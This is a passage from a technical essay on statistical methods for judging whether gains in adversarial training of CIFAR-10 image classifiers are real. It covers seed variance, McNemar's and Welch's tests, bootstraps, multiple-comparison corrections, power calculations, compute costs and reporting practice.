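| 5 | 45% | 59% |
| 10 | 26% | 35% |
| 29 | 10% | 5% |
| 59 | 5% | 0.2% |

Three successful runs are weak evidence that a method is reliable. Li and colleagues also trained TRADES with a learning rate that fell during training, and none of the three runs at $\beta=3$ failed. This is compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%, only slightly below the 70% they observed with a constant learning rate. Pan notes that his four guarded runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 53%. He relies more on the observation that validation accuracy in healthy runs never came close to triggering the guard, but this can't rule out failures that validation accuracy doesn't show.

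The evidence is better for the multi-step methods that Gowal and colleagues trained ten times in each of three settings. The spreads were small and the attacks were strong, so it is unlikely that any of those 30 runs failed. If the failure rate is the same in all three settings, it is probably below 10%.

A few runs give only a rough estimate of how often training fails. Seven failures in ten runs give a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval of 35% to 93% for the failure rate, and two in four give 7% to 93%.

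Researchers should therefore show the result of every run. In a variant of Pan's method that continuously pulls the weights toward their average, five seeds gave robust accuracies of 50.45, 50.29, 50.39, 7.14 and 50.11%. The mean and standard deviation, 41.7 ± 19.3%, make the method look mediocre and noisy, while the median of 50.3% hides the failure. The five results together show that the method usually works but sometimes collapses. They would be much less informative under a weak attack, because a collapsed run can then score almost as high as the others, or even higher.

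## How should two methods be compared on the same test images?

The confidence intervals of two models can overlap even when the difference in their accuracy is significant, especially if both were tested on the same images. Suppose that model A has a robust accuracy of 50.5% and model B 49.5%, both on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Their separate 95% intervals run from 49.5% to 51.5% and from 48.5% to 50.5%. Many readers would attribute the one-point gain to chance because these intervals overlap, but the overlap alone doesn't establish that.

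The overlap check is too strict even for two separate test sets. Two intervals of ±0.98 points stop overlapping only when the gap reaches 1.96 points. But independent standard errors combine through their squares, so a gap of 1.39 points is already significant at the 5% level. Raschka (2018), in *Algorithm Comparison*, a set of university lecture notes, treats the overlap check as analogous to a z-test for two proportions. The two agree only roughly, since insisting on separate intervals amounts to testing at the 0.6% level. The z-test itself is

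$$z=\frac{\hat p_A-\hat p_B}{\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)/n}}$$

where $\bar p$ is the average of the two accuracies. For the one-point gain, $z$ is 1.4, which is below the usual threshold of 1.96. (Raschka's notes divide by the combined size of the two test sets, which halves the standard error and would wrongly turn 1.4 into 2.8.)

The z-test assumes that the two models' error rates are independent, but they aren't when both models are evaluated on the same test set (Dietterich, 1998, *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*).

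### Counting discordant images

Only discordant images, on which one model is robustly correct and the other is not, provide information about which of models A and B is better. Let $b$ be the number of images that only A gets right and $c$ the number that only B gets right. AutoAttack alters an image differently for each model, but the two results still form a pair because both start from the same original image.

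If the models have the same true robust accuracy, each discordant image is equally likely to favour either one. It then adds +1 or −1 to $b-c$ like a fair coin, with variance 1, so $b-c$ has a variance of $b+c$. Dividing by the standard deviation gives

$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

This is McNemar's test, which, as Raschka notes, Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947. The squared form in Stata's *Approximate statistical tests for comparing binary classifier error rates using h2oml* (2025) is equivalent, with a threshold of 3.84 instead of 1.96. Dietterich's version first reduces the difference between $b$ and $c$ by one, to allow for counts being whole numbers. This changes almost nothing when there are hundreds of discordant images. With fewer than about 25, exact binomial probabilities are safer. Even if all the discordant images favour one model, there must be at least six to reach the 5%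 level.

Suppose that 12% of the images, or 1,200, are discordant. If A leads by one point, A alone is correct on 650 of them and B alone on 550, so $z=100/\sqrt{1200}=2.9$, with a p-value of 0.004. The unpaired test gave $z=1.4$ for the same two accuracies.

The size of the gain also needs an interval. Each image contributes 1, 0 or −1 to the difference, and the standard error of the average is

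$$\text{SE}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}\approx\frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}$$

In the example this is 0.35 points, so the 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.3 to 1.7 points.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends paired comparisons for language models and expresses the benefit through the correlation $\rho$ between two models' results on the same items:

$$\text{SE}_{A-B}^2=\text{SE}_A^2+\text{SE}_B^2-2\rho\,\text{SE}_A\text{SE}_B$$

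When both methods have 50% accuracy and exactly one of them is correct on 12% of the images, $\rho$ is 0.76, and pairing removes about three quarters of the variance of the accuracy difference. Miller's worked example gives a reduction of one third for a correlation of 0.5, but the formula gives one half.

### How many discordant images are too many?

McNemar's test needs results for each image, which papers rarely publish. A reader who knows only the two accuracies can turn the test around. A lead of $d$ images is significant at the 5% level only if

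$$b+c\le\left(\frac{d}{1.96}\right)^2$$

| Lead (images) | Lead (points) | Most discordant images allowed | Share of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.20 | 104 | 1% |
| 42 | 0.42 | 459 | 5% |
| 75 | 0.75 | 1,464 | 15% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 2,603 | 26% |
| 150 | 1.50 | 5,857 | 59% |
| 200 | 2.00 | 10,412 | always satisfied |

Two unrelated models with 50% robust accuracy would be discordant on about 5,000 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Even then, a lead of 139 images would be significant, so a gap of 1.4 points or more between two models on the full test set is very unlikely to come from the choice of images. Whether a smaller lead is significant depends on how similar the models are.

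Discordance rates for robust models under attack are hard to find. The agreement rates that Klabunde and colleagues measured are not a substitute, because they come from unattacked images and count two different wrong labels as a disagreement.

The 17 robust models that Schwinn and colleagues attacked split on 42.1% of the images, which gives a rough estimate of how often two models are discordant. The average pair would be discordant on 5% of the test set if only one model differed from the rest on each of those images, and on 22% if the models always split as evenly as possible. So 12% is plausible for two models trained with different methods, and a lead of 100 images is probably significant, while a lead of 42 probably isn't. In the earlier example with 30% borderline images, even two runs of the same method would be discordant on about 1,500 images.

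*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of language models and found that the paired standard error is usually about as large as the standard error of one model's accuracy. At 50% accuracy, this means that 25% of items are discordant. Pairs of image classifiers should normally have fewer discordant items, because language models usually sample their answers at random, which makes even similar models differ.

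There is also some indirect evidence that difficulty depends mostly on the image. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) reports that, in MNIST networks trained with five seeds for each type of training, the size of the perturbation needed to fool a network varied less between seeds for one image than between images for one seed. However, handwritten digits are much easier to classify than CIFAR-10 images, so this supports pairing in general more than any particular rate.

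### From two models to two training methods

McNemar's test compares two trained models. Dietterich warns that it doesn't measure the randomness of training, so researchers should use it to compare learning algorithms only if they believe this randomness is small.

Dietterich nevertheless considered McNemar's test the only one of the five he studied with an acceptable false-positive rate when each algorithm can run only once. He simulated pairs of algorithms with equal overall error rates, each better on a different half of the data, so that an unbalanced sample could make either look superior. For algorithms that can run ten times, he recommended splitting the data in half five times, training on each half and testing on the other. This procedure suits adversarial training poorly because robust accuracy depends heavily on the amount of training data, and a method that wins with half the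 images may not win with all of them.

With a fixed training set, researchers can instead train each method $k$ times and compare the averages, $\bar A$ and $\bar B$. The variance of the difference has two parts:

$$\text{Var}(\bar A-\bar B)=\frac{s_A^2+s_B^2}{k}+\frac{1}{n}\text{Var}_i(p_{A,i}-p_{B,i})$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the seed standard deviations, and $p_{A,i}$ and $p_{B,i}$ are the two methods' success rates on image $i$. The first part comes from variation between training runs on a fixed test set. The second comes from the choice of test images, which matters because method A may do better on some images and method B on others. Images on which both methods have the same success rate add nothing to the second part, however hard they are. Wang divides the uncertainty in the same way for language models, with repeated answers in place of repeated training runs.

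Take seed standard deviations of 0.27 points and suppose that the difference in success rates has a standard deviation of 0.15 across images. In squared points, the variance with one run each is

$$0.27^2+0.27^2+\frac{15^2}{10{,}000}=0.146+0.0225=0.168$$

With one run of each method, the standard error of the difference is 0.41 points, so the 95% margin is about ±0.8 points. Five runs each reduce the margin to ±0.45 points. Even with unlimited runs, a margin of ±0.29 points would remain because the test set is finite. If the difference between the methods varied more from image to image, with a standard deviation of 0.30, the margin with five runs each would be ±0.68 points.

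#### When single runs are enough

The formula also shows when McNemar's test on two single runs can substitute for a comparison of methods. If errors on different images are independent within a run, chance differences on borderline images produce discordant images, which the test already counts. In the example above, two single runs would be discordant on about 1,680 images, so McNemar's test would give a margin of 0.8 points, the same as the combined formula.

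Jordan found that errors were almost independent in fully trained ordinary networks, but not in short or unstable training. Suppose the true robust accuracy of each method's models also varied between runs by 0.20 points, in addition to the chance variation in the example. McNemar's test doesn't account for this extra variation, so its false-positive rate for two equally good methods would rise from 5% to about 11%. The rate could be far higher for certified robustness, where Le and Cao found that some seeds' advantages carried over to new images. If one run has collapsed, the test will strongly favor the other method, even if both methods collapse equally often.

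Researchers with several runs of the same method can check for this by applying McNemar's test to pairs of those runs. About 5% of the pairs should differ significantly at the 5% level. Wang made a similar comparison between training seeds of language models and found more significant differences than expected on the nq benchmark and fewer on HellaSwag, so the result of the check can depend on the test data as well as on the training.

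Per-image results also help estimate the seed standard deviation from a few runs. In Wang's simulation with 100 items and five runs, an estimate of the variance between runs that used item-level results was about 500 times less variable than one that used only the five averages. But Wang warns that the item-level estimate is valid only if the seed acts independently on each item, which holds for random answers but not in general for training seeds. If some runs are truly better than others, the estimate will be too low.

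### Tests for repeated runs

When a paper gives only the overall accuracy of each run, or their mean and standard deviation, Welch's t-test is the natural choice. It doesn't assume that both methods have the same spread:

$$t=\frac{\bar A-\bar B}{\sqrt{s_A^2/k_A+s_B^2/k_B}}$$

With five runs each and equal spreads, the threshold is 2.31 instead of 1.96.

For instance, *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* gives AutoAttack results over three seeds at the 8/255 limit. Its new one-step method reached 42.43 ± 0.58%, and the strongest rival reached 41.65 ± 0.45%. If the ± values are standard deviations, $t$ is 1.84, below the threshold of 2.85, so the 0.78-point gap is not significant. If they were half-widths of 95% intervals, $t$ would be 4.6 and the gap would be significant.

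Welch's test accounts only for variation between runs. With enough runs, it will detect a difference of 0.1 percentage points on the 10,000 test images, although a different set of 10,000 might reverse it. To make a claim about new images, researchers need to add the second part of the combined formula to the variance.

#### What to vary between runs

In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) studied how much each source of randomness affects results on five tasks, including ordinary CIFAR-10 classification. Resampling the data had the largest effect. Changing the initial weights generally produced less than half as much variance.

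This matters because runs that share a fixed choice also share its luck. If their results have a variance $V$ and a correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{V}{k}+\frac{k-1}{k}\rho V$$

As $k$ grows, this approaches $\rho V$, so any number of such runs is equivalent to at most $1/\rho$ independent ones. Bouthillier and colleagues compared such runs with independent runs that also repeated the tuning of settings such as the learning rate. When they changed only the initial weights, a hundred runs were equivalent to about two independent ones at best. When they varied everything except the tuning, a hundred runs were equivalent to between two and a hundred, depending on the task. Not repeating the tuning reduced the computing time from 1,070 hours to 21. In adversarial training, it takes little extra computing to vary the data order, the augmentation and the choice of validation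 images along with the weights.

Bouthillier and colleagues also recommend giving both methods the same seeds, so that random variation common to both cancels. This is harmless but probably achieves little here, because almost any change to a method changes the course of training, as Jordan found by altering a single weight. Without pairing, the variance of the difference between two methods is the sum of their variances. The appendix by Bouthillier and colleagues adds the standard deviations instead, which for two standard deviations of 0.27 points would give 0.54 rather than the correct 0.38.

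#### The probability that A beats B

Bouthillier and colleagues suggest estimating the probability that a run of method A scores higher than a run of method B, instead of comparing averages. They accept A as better if the 95% interval for this probability lies entirely above 0.5 and its upper end exceeds 0.75. They chose 0.75 because it separated noise from typical published improvements on their five tasks.

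They simulated comparisons to measure the error rates:

| Rule for preferring A | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| One run each, gap above a fixed threshold | about 10% | about 75% |
| Average of 50 runs each, gap above the same threshold | under 5% | about 90% |
| Probability that A beats B, 50 runs each | about 5% | about 30% |

Comparing averages did poorly because the threshold was set at about two standard deviations of a single run, to match typical published gains. The simulation didn't include a t-test, which requires a smaller difference as the number of runs grows. It is therefore good evidence against using single runs or fixed thresholds, but it doesn't show that the new criterion is better than Welch's test.

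For robust accuracy, a 0.75 probability that one method outperforms the other is also a low threshold. If results are normally distributed and each method's standard deviation across seeds is 0.27 points, a true gain of only 0.26 points is enough to reach it, and a gain of one point gives a probability above 0.99. This measure is most useful to someone who will train a method only once.

Bouthillier and colleagues calculate that 29 runs of each method are needed to reliably detect a 0.75 probability that method A beats method B. They compute an interval for this probability with a bootstrap, which draws new samples from the observed pairs of runs. The interval can mislead when there are very few runs. If there are three pairs and A wins them all, every sample gives a probability of 1, so the interval has no width, although two equal methods would produce this result one time in eight. Bouthillier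 and colleagues recommend the bootstrap only for estimates below 0.95.

#### Resampling runs and images

A two-level bootstrap accounts for variation across both runs and test images. Researchers start with a table for each method showing which images each run classified correctly under attack. They draw $k$ runs of each method with replacement, then draw 10,000 images with replacement, and calculate the difference between the two methods' average accuracies. They repeat this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the differences form the interval.

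Each resampling draw has to use the same images for every run and keep all of an image's results together. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) similarly resamples all paraphrases of a question as a group because their answers are not independent.

The two-level bootstrap can overstate the uncertainty. If errors are independent, it adds chance variation on borderline images once when it redraws the runs and again when it redraws the images. With $k$ runs, it counts the variance from this source $3-2/k$ times on average, or 2.6 times for five runs. In the worked example, the margin would be about 0.61 points instead of 0.45. If the differences between runs are real, the bootstrap understates their variance, counting only $(k-1)/k$ of it, or two-thirds with three runs.

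Averaging each image's results over the runs and then resampling only the images avoids the double counting but leaves out real differences between runs. Wang shows how much averaging can help by comparing two language models on 500 programming tasks. With one answer per task, the paired bootstrap gave a z of 1.7. After averaging over five consecutive checkpoints (versions of each model saved at different points in training), it gave 3.5.

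The choice between these tests depends mainly on what results are available:

| Available results | Suitable comparison | Variation covered |
|---|---|---|
| Per-image results for two released models | McNemar's test | test images |
| Overall accuracy of several runs per method | Welch's t-test | runs |
| Per-image results for several runs per method | combined formula or two-level bootstrap | runs and test images |
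| Overall accuracy of about 30 runs per method | probability that A beats B | runs |

Bouthillier and colleagues note that their framework doesn't apply to models that someone else has trained. Anyone comparing downloaded weights can therefore use only the first row.

### Many comparisons at once

If the methods being compared have the same robust accuracy, a test at the 5% significance level gives a false positive in one of 20 comparisons on average. The chance of at least one false positive in $m$ independent tests is $1-0.95^m$, which is 23% for five tests, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty.

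The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, each p-value has to be below 0.0025, which raises the threshold for $z$ from 1.96 to 3.02. A lead of 100 images is then significant only if there are at most about 1,090 discordant images, compared with 2,603 without the correction. The earlier example, with 1,200 discordant images and a p-value of 0.004, would remain significant after correcting for up to 12 comparisons.

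The one-step method in the Welch example had the highest average robust accuracy at all four perturbation limits. Comparing it with the strongest rival at each limit, and again reading the ± values as standard deviations, gives these results:

| Limit | Lead (points) | $t$ | p-value (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 1.42 | 3.4 | 0.04 |
| 4/255 | 0.54 | 2.1 | 0.15 |
| 8/255 | 0.78 | 1.8 | 0.14 |
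| 10/255 | 3.39 | 5.5 | 0.008 |

Two of the leads are significant on their own. With a Bonferroni threshold of 0.0125 for four comparisons, only the lead at 10/255 remains.

Holm's method is slightly less strict and gives the same protection. It compares the smallest p-value with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. It gives the same answer here. When a few false positives among many findings are acceptable, researchers can instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results they declare significant.

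Some robustness papers correct for multiple comparisons. Talluri compares seven configurations on three measures and divides the significance threshold of 0.05 by 21, which gives 0.0024. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses a false-discovery correction for six correlations across 17 robust ImageNet models. Neither paper tests whether one training method gives higher robust accuracy than another, and McNemar's test seems to be rare in papers that make that claim.

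The number of comparisons depends on the claim. Comparing every pair in a benchmark of 21 methods takes 210 comparisons, but comparing 20 of them with the other as a common baseline takes only 20. Researchers should train that baseline several times, since one unlucky run would make all 20 methods look better than they are. They should also include the versions they tried and dropped when counting comparisons.

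Testing on several datasets requires a correction for multiple testing if success on any one of them would count as an improvement, but not if the method has to win significantly on every dataset, because each additional dataset then makes a false claim less likely. A rank test with one result per dataset is rarely an option, because the usual two-sided Wilcoxon test can't reach the 5% level with fewer than six datasets, and Bouthillier and colleagues observe that papers often use only three to five.

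In competitions with hundreds of entries, the correction for multiple comparisons becomes so strict that choosing a single winner is partly arbitrary. Bouthillier and colleagues advise authors to highlight every method that is not significantly worse than the best, not only the one with the highest score.

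## How many training runs does it take to detect a given gain, and what should be reported?

Researchers can use the tests above to check a gain after the runs have finished. When they plan an experiment, they don't yet know the gain, so they need to decide the smallest gain they want to be able to detect before they choose the number of runs.

### From a gain to a number of runs

Suppose that researchers train two methods $k$ times each and that both have a seed standard deviation of $s$. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/k}$, and it is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. A true gain exactly as large as this threshold would be significant only about half the time, because chance lowers the measured difference as often as it raises it. Researchers usually aim for a power of 80%, which means that a real gain of size $d$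 gives a significant result in four experiments out of five. For that, $d$ has to lie 0.84 standard errors above the threshold:

$$d=(1.96+0.84)\,s\sqrt{\frac{2}{k}}\quad\Rightarrow\quad k=15.7\,\frac{s^2}{d^2}$$

Detecting half the gain takes four times as many runs.

The formula assumes the spread is known. In practice, researchers estimate it from the same few runs, so they need the t distribution, which has higher thresholds. Each cell below gives the formula's result, followed in brackets by the smallest number of runs per method that gives a t-test at least 80% power.

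| True gain (points) | Spread 0.25 | Spread 0.4 | Spread 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25 (26) | 63 (64) | 141 (143) |
| 0.5 | 4 (6) | 10 (12) | 23 (24) |
| 1 | 1 (3) | 3 (4) | 6 (7) |
| 2 | 1 (2) | 1 (3) | 1 (3) |

A spread of 0.25 points is close to the pooled spread for multi-step adversarial training. The largest multi-step spread on a full test set was about 0.4 points, and Patil and colleagues found about 0.6 on 1,000 images.

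The number of runs needed depends heavily on the assumed spread. The ten runs that Gowal and colleagues trained without extra images had a spread of 0.23 points, but the 95% interval for the true value was 0.16 to 0.42. Detecting a half-point gain takes three runs per method if the true spread is 0.16 points and 13 if it is 0.42. The calculation assumes that results are roughly normally distributed, so it doesn't apply to methods whose runs sometimes collapse.

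The 29 runs that Bouthillier and colleagues recommend come from a similar formula, for the probability $\gamma$ that a run of one method beats a run of the other:

$$k=\left(\frac{1.645+1.645}{\sqrt{6}\,(\gamma-0.5)}\right)^2$$

With $\gamma=0.75$, this gives 29 runs. If the seed standard deviation is 0.27 points, a probability of 0.75 corresponds to a gain of 0.26 points, for which a t-test with 80% power needs about 18 runs. The first figure is higher mainly because it allows for missing only 5% of real gains instead of 20%. For probabilities below 0.55, the formula requires more than 700 runs of each method.

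### What three, five or ten runs can show

Most researchers can't choose the number of runs freely, so the table below shows what gains a small number can detect. The first three columns of results are in units of the seed standard deviation, and the last gives the detectable gain in points when that standard deviation is 0.27 points.

| Runs per method | 95% half-width for one average | Smallest significant difference | Gain detected with 80% power | The same gain in points |
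|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.0 | 4.3 | 5.7 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.4 |

Two runs give such a poor estimate of the spread that the confidence interval for their average is almost useless. Adding one more makes the interval less than a third as wide, a bigger improvement than any later run gives.

With three runs each, two methods have to differ by about 0.6 points for the difference to be significant. If a method's true gain were 0.5 points, the measured gain would be significant in only about 40% of such experiments. In those experiments it would usually be larger than the true gain, because smaller measured gains rarely reach significance.

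Researchers should fix the number of runs in advance. If they train a few models, test, and add more whenever the result isn't yet significant, each test adds another chance of a false positive. Testing at five evenly spaced points raises the false-positive rate from 5% to about 14%.

### When only more test images help

The calculations so far apply to one fixed set of test images. For a claim about new images, the combined formula for comparing two methods adds a part for the choice of images. Let $\tau$ be the standard error from that part. The number of runs per method then becomes

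$$k=\frac{2s^2}{d^2/7.85-\tau^2}$$

In the earlier example, $s$ was 0.27 points and $\tau$ was 0.15 points on 10,000 images. Detecting a half-point gain then takes about 16 runs per method instead of five. If the gain is smaller than $2.8\tau$, or 0.42 points here, the denominator is negative and no number of runs is enough.

The two parts of the variance are equal at $2s^2/\tau^2$ runs, which is between six and seven in this example. With more runs than that, the images contribute more uncertainty than the seeds, and doubling the number of runs removes less than a quarter of the total variance. Doubling the number of images would halve the total variance if errors on different images are independent.

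Detecting a gain of 0.2 points with five runs per method would take roughly 100,000 test images, ten times as many as the CIFAR-10 test set contains. Running AutoAttack on that many images for all ten models would take about 1,180 hours on one graphics processor, based on the 11.8 hours per 10,000 images that Croce and colleagues measured.

### What repetition costs

Adversarial training takes more computation than ordinary training because each step attacks the training images before the network learns from them. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured this computation in forward passes, where one pass classifies a batch of images once. An ordinary training step takes about three passes' worth of computation. A TRADES step takes about 27, of which 20 go to the ten PGD steps, one to the clean predictions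 that the attack needs and six to the loss and the weight update. One TRADES run therefore takes about as much computation as nine ordinary runs of the same length.

A well-equipped group can still train a network of moderate size several times. Gowal and colleagues needed about 1.5 hours on 32 cores of Google's TPU v3 processors to train one WRN-28-10 without extra data. At a spread of 0.25 points, detecting a half-point gain takes six runs of each method, and these 12 runs would take 18 hours on that hardware. On one graphics processor, a run of the similar WRN-34-10 takes about 32 hours, so 12 runs would take 16 days. Gowal and colleagues trained more than 150 models for their paper, but these covered many settings, with ten runs for the baseline and only two for each other setting.

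Later record-setting models took far more computation to train. Bartoldson and colleagues reached a robust accuracy of 73.71% with a WRN-94-16 trained on 500 million images, most of them synthetic. They estimate the number of arithmetic operations in a training run as 7,822 times the number of weights times the number of training images. Judging by the sizes of their shallower networks, the WRN-94-16 probably has about 365 million weights. Training it would then take $1.4\times10^{21}$ operations, about 500 times as many as for the WRN-28-10. At the peak speed they give for an H100 processor, one run on a single H100 would take about 39 days, and ten runs would take more than a year. Real training doesn't reach peak speed, so it would take longer.

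In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues reached 74.97% with a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They trained it for 10,000 epochs at 3.18 updates per second, with 1,024 images per update. If an epoch is 50,000 images, as is usual for CIFAR-10, the run took about 43 hours on a TPU system with 256 cores. They report a single figure for each setting.

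### Substitutes for repeated runs

#### A smaller model

Researchers who can't repeat a large model's training run can repeat a small model's and use the spread in its robust accuracy for both models. This assumes that the spread doesn't depend on model size, which nobody seems to have tested directly for adversarial training. If they also measure the gain on the small model, they assume that the gain doesn't depend on size either.

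Wu and colleagues rely on the second assumption in their vision transformer paper. They changed the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, and tested whether this also helped WideResNets. They used a WRN-28-10 because they lacked the computing power for the WRN-70-16 that held the earlier record. Robust accuracy was 67.42% with the new optimiser and 67.31% with the old one, and they concluded that WideResNets don't benefit. But if the seed standard deviation is 0.27 points, the difference between two single runs has a margin of error of 0.75 points either way, so the new optimiser could have raised robust accuracy by almost 0.9 points or lowered it by 0.6. The smaller model saved enough computing time for repeated runs, which would have made the conclusion much stronger.

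They also used a smaller transformer to choose the TRADES penalty weight. Robust accuracy was 71.31% with $\beta=3$ and 70.98% with $\beta=5$, and they describe $\beta=3$ as markedly superior. Clean accuracy differed by more, almost one point. Detecting a 0.33-point difference in robust accuracy would take about 12 runs per setting if transformers vary as much between seeds as the networks measured so far.

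A gain can also disappear when the training data change. Gowal and colleagues tested MART, a variant of adversarial training that gives more weight to misclassified images. Without extra training images, one MART model scored 1.13 points above the average of the PGD runs, but with extra images, another scored 0.16 points below the average. The change is probably too large to come from seeds alone.

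#### Repeating only the baseline

A group can train the baseline ten times and the new method once. The spread of the baseline then has to stand in for that of the new method. Under this assumption, the gap between the single run and the baseline's average is significant if it exceeds

$$2.26\,s\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{10}}=2.37\,s$$

or 0.64 points for a spread of 0.27. If the new method actually had twice the baseline's spread, the false-positive rate would rise from 5% to about 27%. One run also says very little about how often the new method fails.

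This is a poor use of 11 runs for comparing two methods. With five runs of one method and six of the other, a difference of 1.37 standard deviations, or 0.37 points, would be significant. Repeating the baseline many times makes more sense when many methods are compared with it. With $m$ new methods and a fixed total number of runs, the errors of the comparisons are smallest when the baseline gets $\sqrt{m}$ times as many runs as each new method, or about 4.5 times as many for 20 methods.

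Researchers should train the baseline in their own code. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, found some of the best-performing techniques hard to reproduce exactly and suspect that small changes in the training set-up affect them. A figure copied from another paper can differ from what the researchers' own code would produce, for reasons that the standard deviation across seeds doesn't measure. Not every mismatch is evidence of a difference in set-up, however. When Gowal and colleagues retrained a model from Rice and colleagues with the same settings, they got 52.91% instead of 53.38%. They mention possible differences in data preparation and initial weights, but two runs of the same code could easily differ by 0.47 points.

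#### Per-image results

If researchers publish which test images each model classified correctly under attack, others can compare the models with McNemar's test without training anything. Each model's results on 10,000 images fit into 1,250 bytes, and every AutoAttack evaluation already produces them. When used to compare training methods, the test assumes that the errors of one run are independent across images, so it works best together with at least a few repeated runs.

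#### Many settings, one run each

Bartoldson and colleagues spent their computing time on breadth. Their 238 runs covered at least 233 combinations of model and dataset, so almost none were repeats. They fitted curves to the results, the simplest of which has the form

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}+E$$

where $L$ is the loss on test images, $N$ the number of weights, $D$ the number of training images, and the other letters are constants that the fit determines. Because many runs contribute to a few constants, the luck of individual runs partly averages out. The approach assumes that the curve has the right shape. The scatter around the curve mixes seed variation with errors of the fit, so it will usually overstate the spread between seeds. For a comparison of two training methods, researchers would need to fit a curve to each.

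### What to report

A reader who wants to check a claimed gain needs the following information:

- The number of runs of each method, including failed ones, and whether the researchers fixed it in advance.
- What changed between runs: the initial weights, the data order, the augmentation, the validation images or only the random choices of the attack.
- What the number after the ± sign means.
- The robust accuracy of every run.
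- The rule for choosing weights within a run and for choosing among runs, and the images used for each choice.

A paper should also report the attack and the number of test images. A complete report can be short. For example, a paper might state that it trained five models with new random weights, data order and augmentation, and for each kept the weights with the best accuracy on 1,024 validation images. It might then report accuracies of 52.3, 52.6, 52.1, 52.7 and 52.4% under AutoAttack on all 10,000 test images. Readers can calculate the average (52.42%), the standard deviation (0.24 points) and any other measure of spread from these values.

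Listing the seed numbers does not replace reporting the results. Bouthillier and colleagues found that results also depended on the GPU model and the software version. For one of their tasks, they could not make training repeatable even with every seed fixed.

### What current rules cover

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, asks authors about error bars in a checklist. The guidelines for that question cover much of the list above. Authors should state which sources of variation the error bars capture, how they calculated them and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error. The item doesn't cover the result of each run or the rule for selecting runs. Authors could also answer "yes" after repeating only the attack on one trained model, as long as they state this.

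Under another item on the checklist, authors should report the computing time of each experimental run and disclose whether the whole project, including preliminary and failed experiments, took more computing time than the reported experiments. This helps reveal hidden selection, because a large gap suggests that they tried many versions before choosing one.

Authors can also answer "no" to the question about error bars, as Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) did in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, leaving the justification blank. This NeurIPS workshop paper isn't typical of the field discussed here, because it mostly tests 36 existing models on altered images, without PGD training. Error bars would still have been useful for its main result, that the attack success rate falls by 3.2 points with each tenfold increase in training data, because this slope was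 estimated from a limited sample of models.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) contains the best-known advice for this field. Its three checklists cover severe flaws, common pitfalls and special cases, but none includes an item on repeated training. The omission made sense at the time, since weak attacks were a much larger source of error than seeds. The paper also recommends releasing the exact models tested and comparing attacks image by image instead of by overall success rate. Both practices make statistical checks easier, and the second produces the data for McNemar's test.

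RobustBench does not require repeated training either. A new entry needs a public paper, a model that meets the leaderboard's technical restrictions and normally a copy of the weights. The leaderboard shows one AutoAttack figure for each model, sometimes with a lower figure from another attack. This is reasonable for ranking trained models, but readers who use the leaderboard to rank training methods are comparing single runs. The operators evaluate the submitted weights themselves, so they could publish per-image results for every entry without further training.

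## Which published gains hold up once the uncertainty is counted?

Most published comparisons compare one trained model with another, so a lead on CIFAR-10 has to reach about 0.8 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. Some well-known gains in adversarial training are at least that large, but many places on the leaderboard are separated by less. A few gains became losses under a stronger attack.

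### New methods against a baseline trained ten times

The two papers by Gowal and colleagues allow a better test than most, because each trained its baseline ten times. A single new run differs significantly from the average of ten if the gap exceeds 2.37 standard deviations. If the reported ± values are standard deviations, the test gives these results:

| New run | Baseline | Gain (points) | Gain needed |
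|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | PGD training | +1.11 | 0.55 |
| TRADES, 500,000 extra images | PGD training, same images | +1.04 | 0.59 |
| MART | PGD training | +1.13 | 0.55 |
| MART, 500,000 extra images | PGD training, same images | −0.16 | 0.59 |
| TRADES with Gaussian samples | TRADES | +0.93 | 0.93 |
| TRADES with VDVAE images | TRADES | +1.07 | 0.93 |
| TRADES with BigGAN images | TRADES | +1.55 | 0.93 |
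| TRADES with StyleGAN2 images | TRADES | +3.73 | 0.93 |
| TRADES with DDPM images | TRADES | +6.29 | 0.93 |

The first four rows come from the 2020 paper. TRADES passes the test with and without extra images, so its advantage over PGD training is likely real. But if the ± values were standard errors, TRADES would need gains of 1.7 and 1.9 points to pass, and it would fail in both cases.

MART's gain holds up only when the model is trained without extra images. The gain may be real but limited to small training sets, though one run per setting is weak evidence for that. Measuring it also requires a strong attack, because Gowal and colleagues found that MART tends to produce moderate gradient masking. One large MART model had a robust accuracy of 71.08% under a 20-step PGD attack but 60.63% under their full set of attacks.

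#### Generated training images

The other five rows come from the 2021 paper, which tested whether generated images can replace extra real ones. Gowal and colleagues sampled a million images from each of several generators trained only on CIFAR-10's training set, and labelled them with an ordinary classifier. They then trained on a mixture of original and generated images. The generators include VDVAE, BigGAN, StyleGAN2 and DDPM, a diffusion model.

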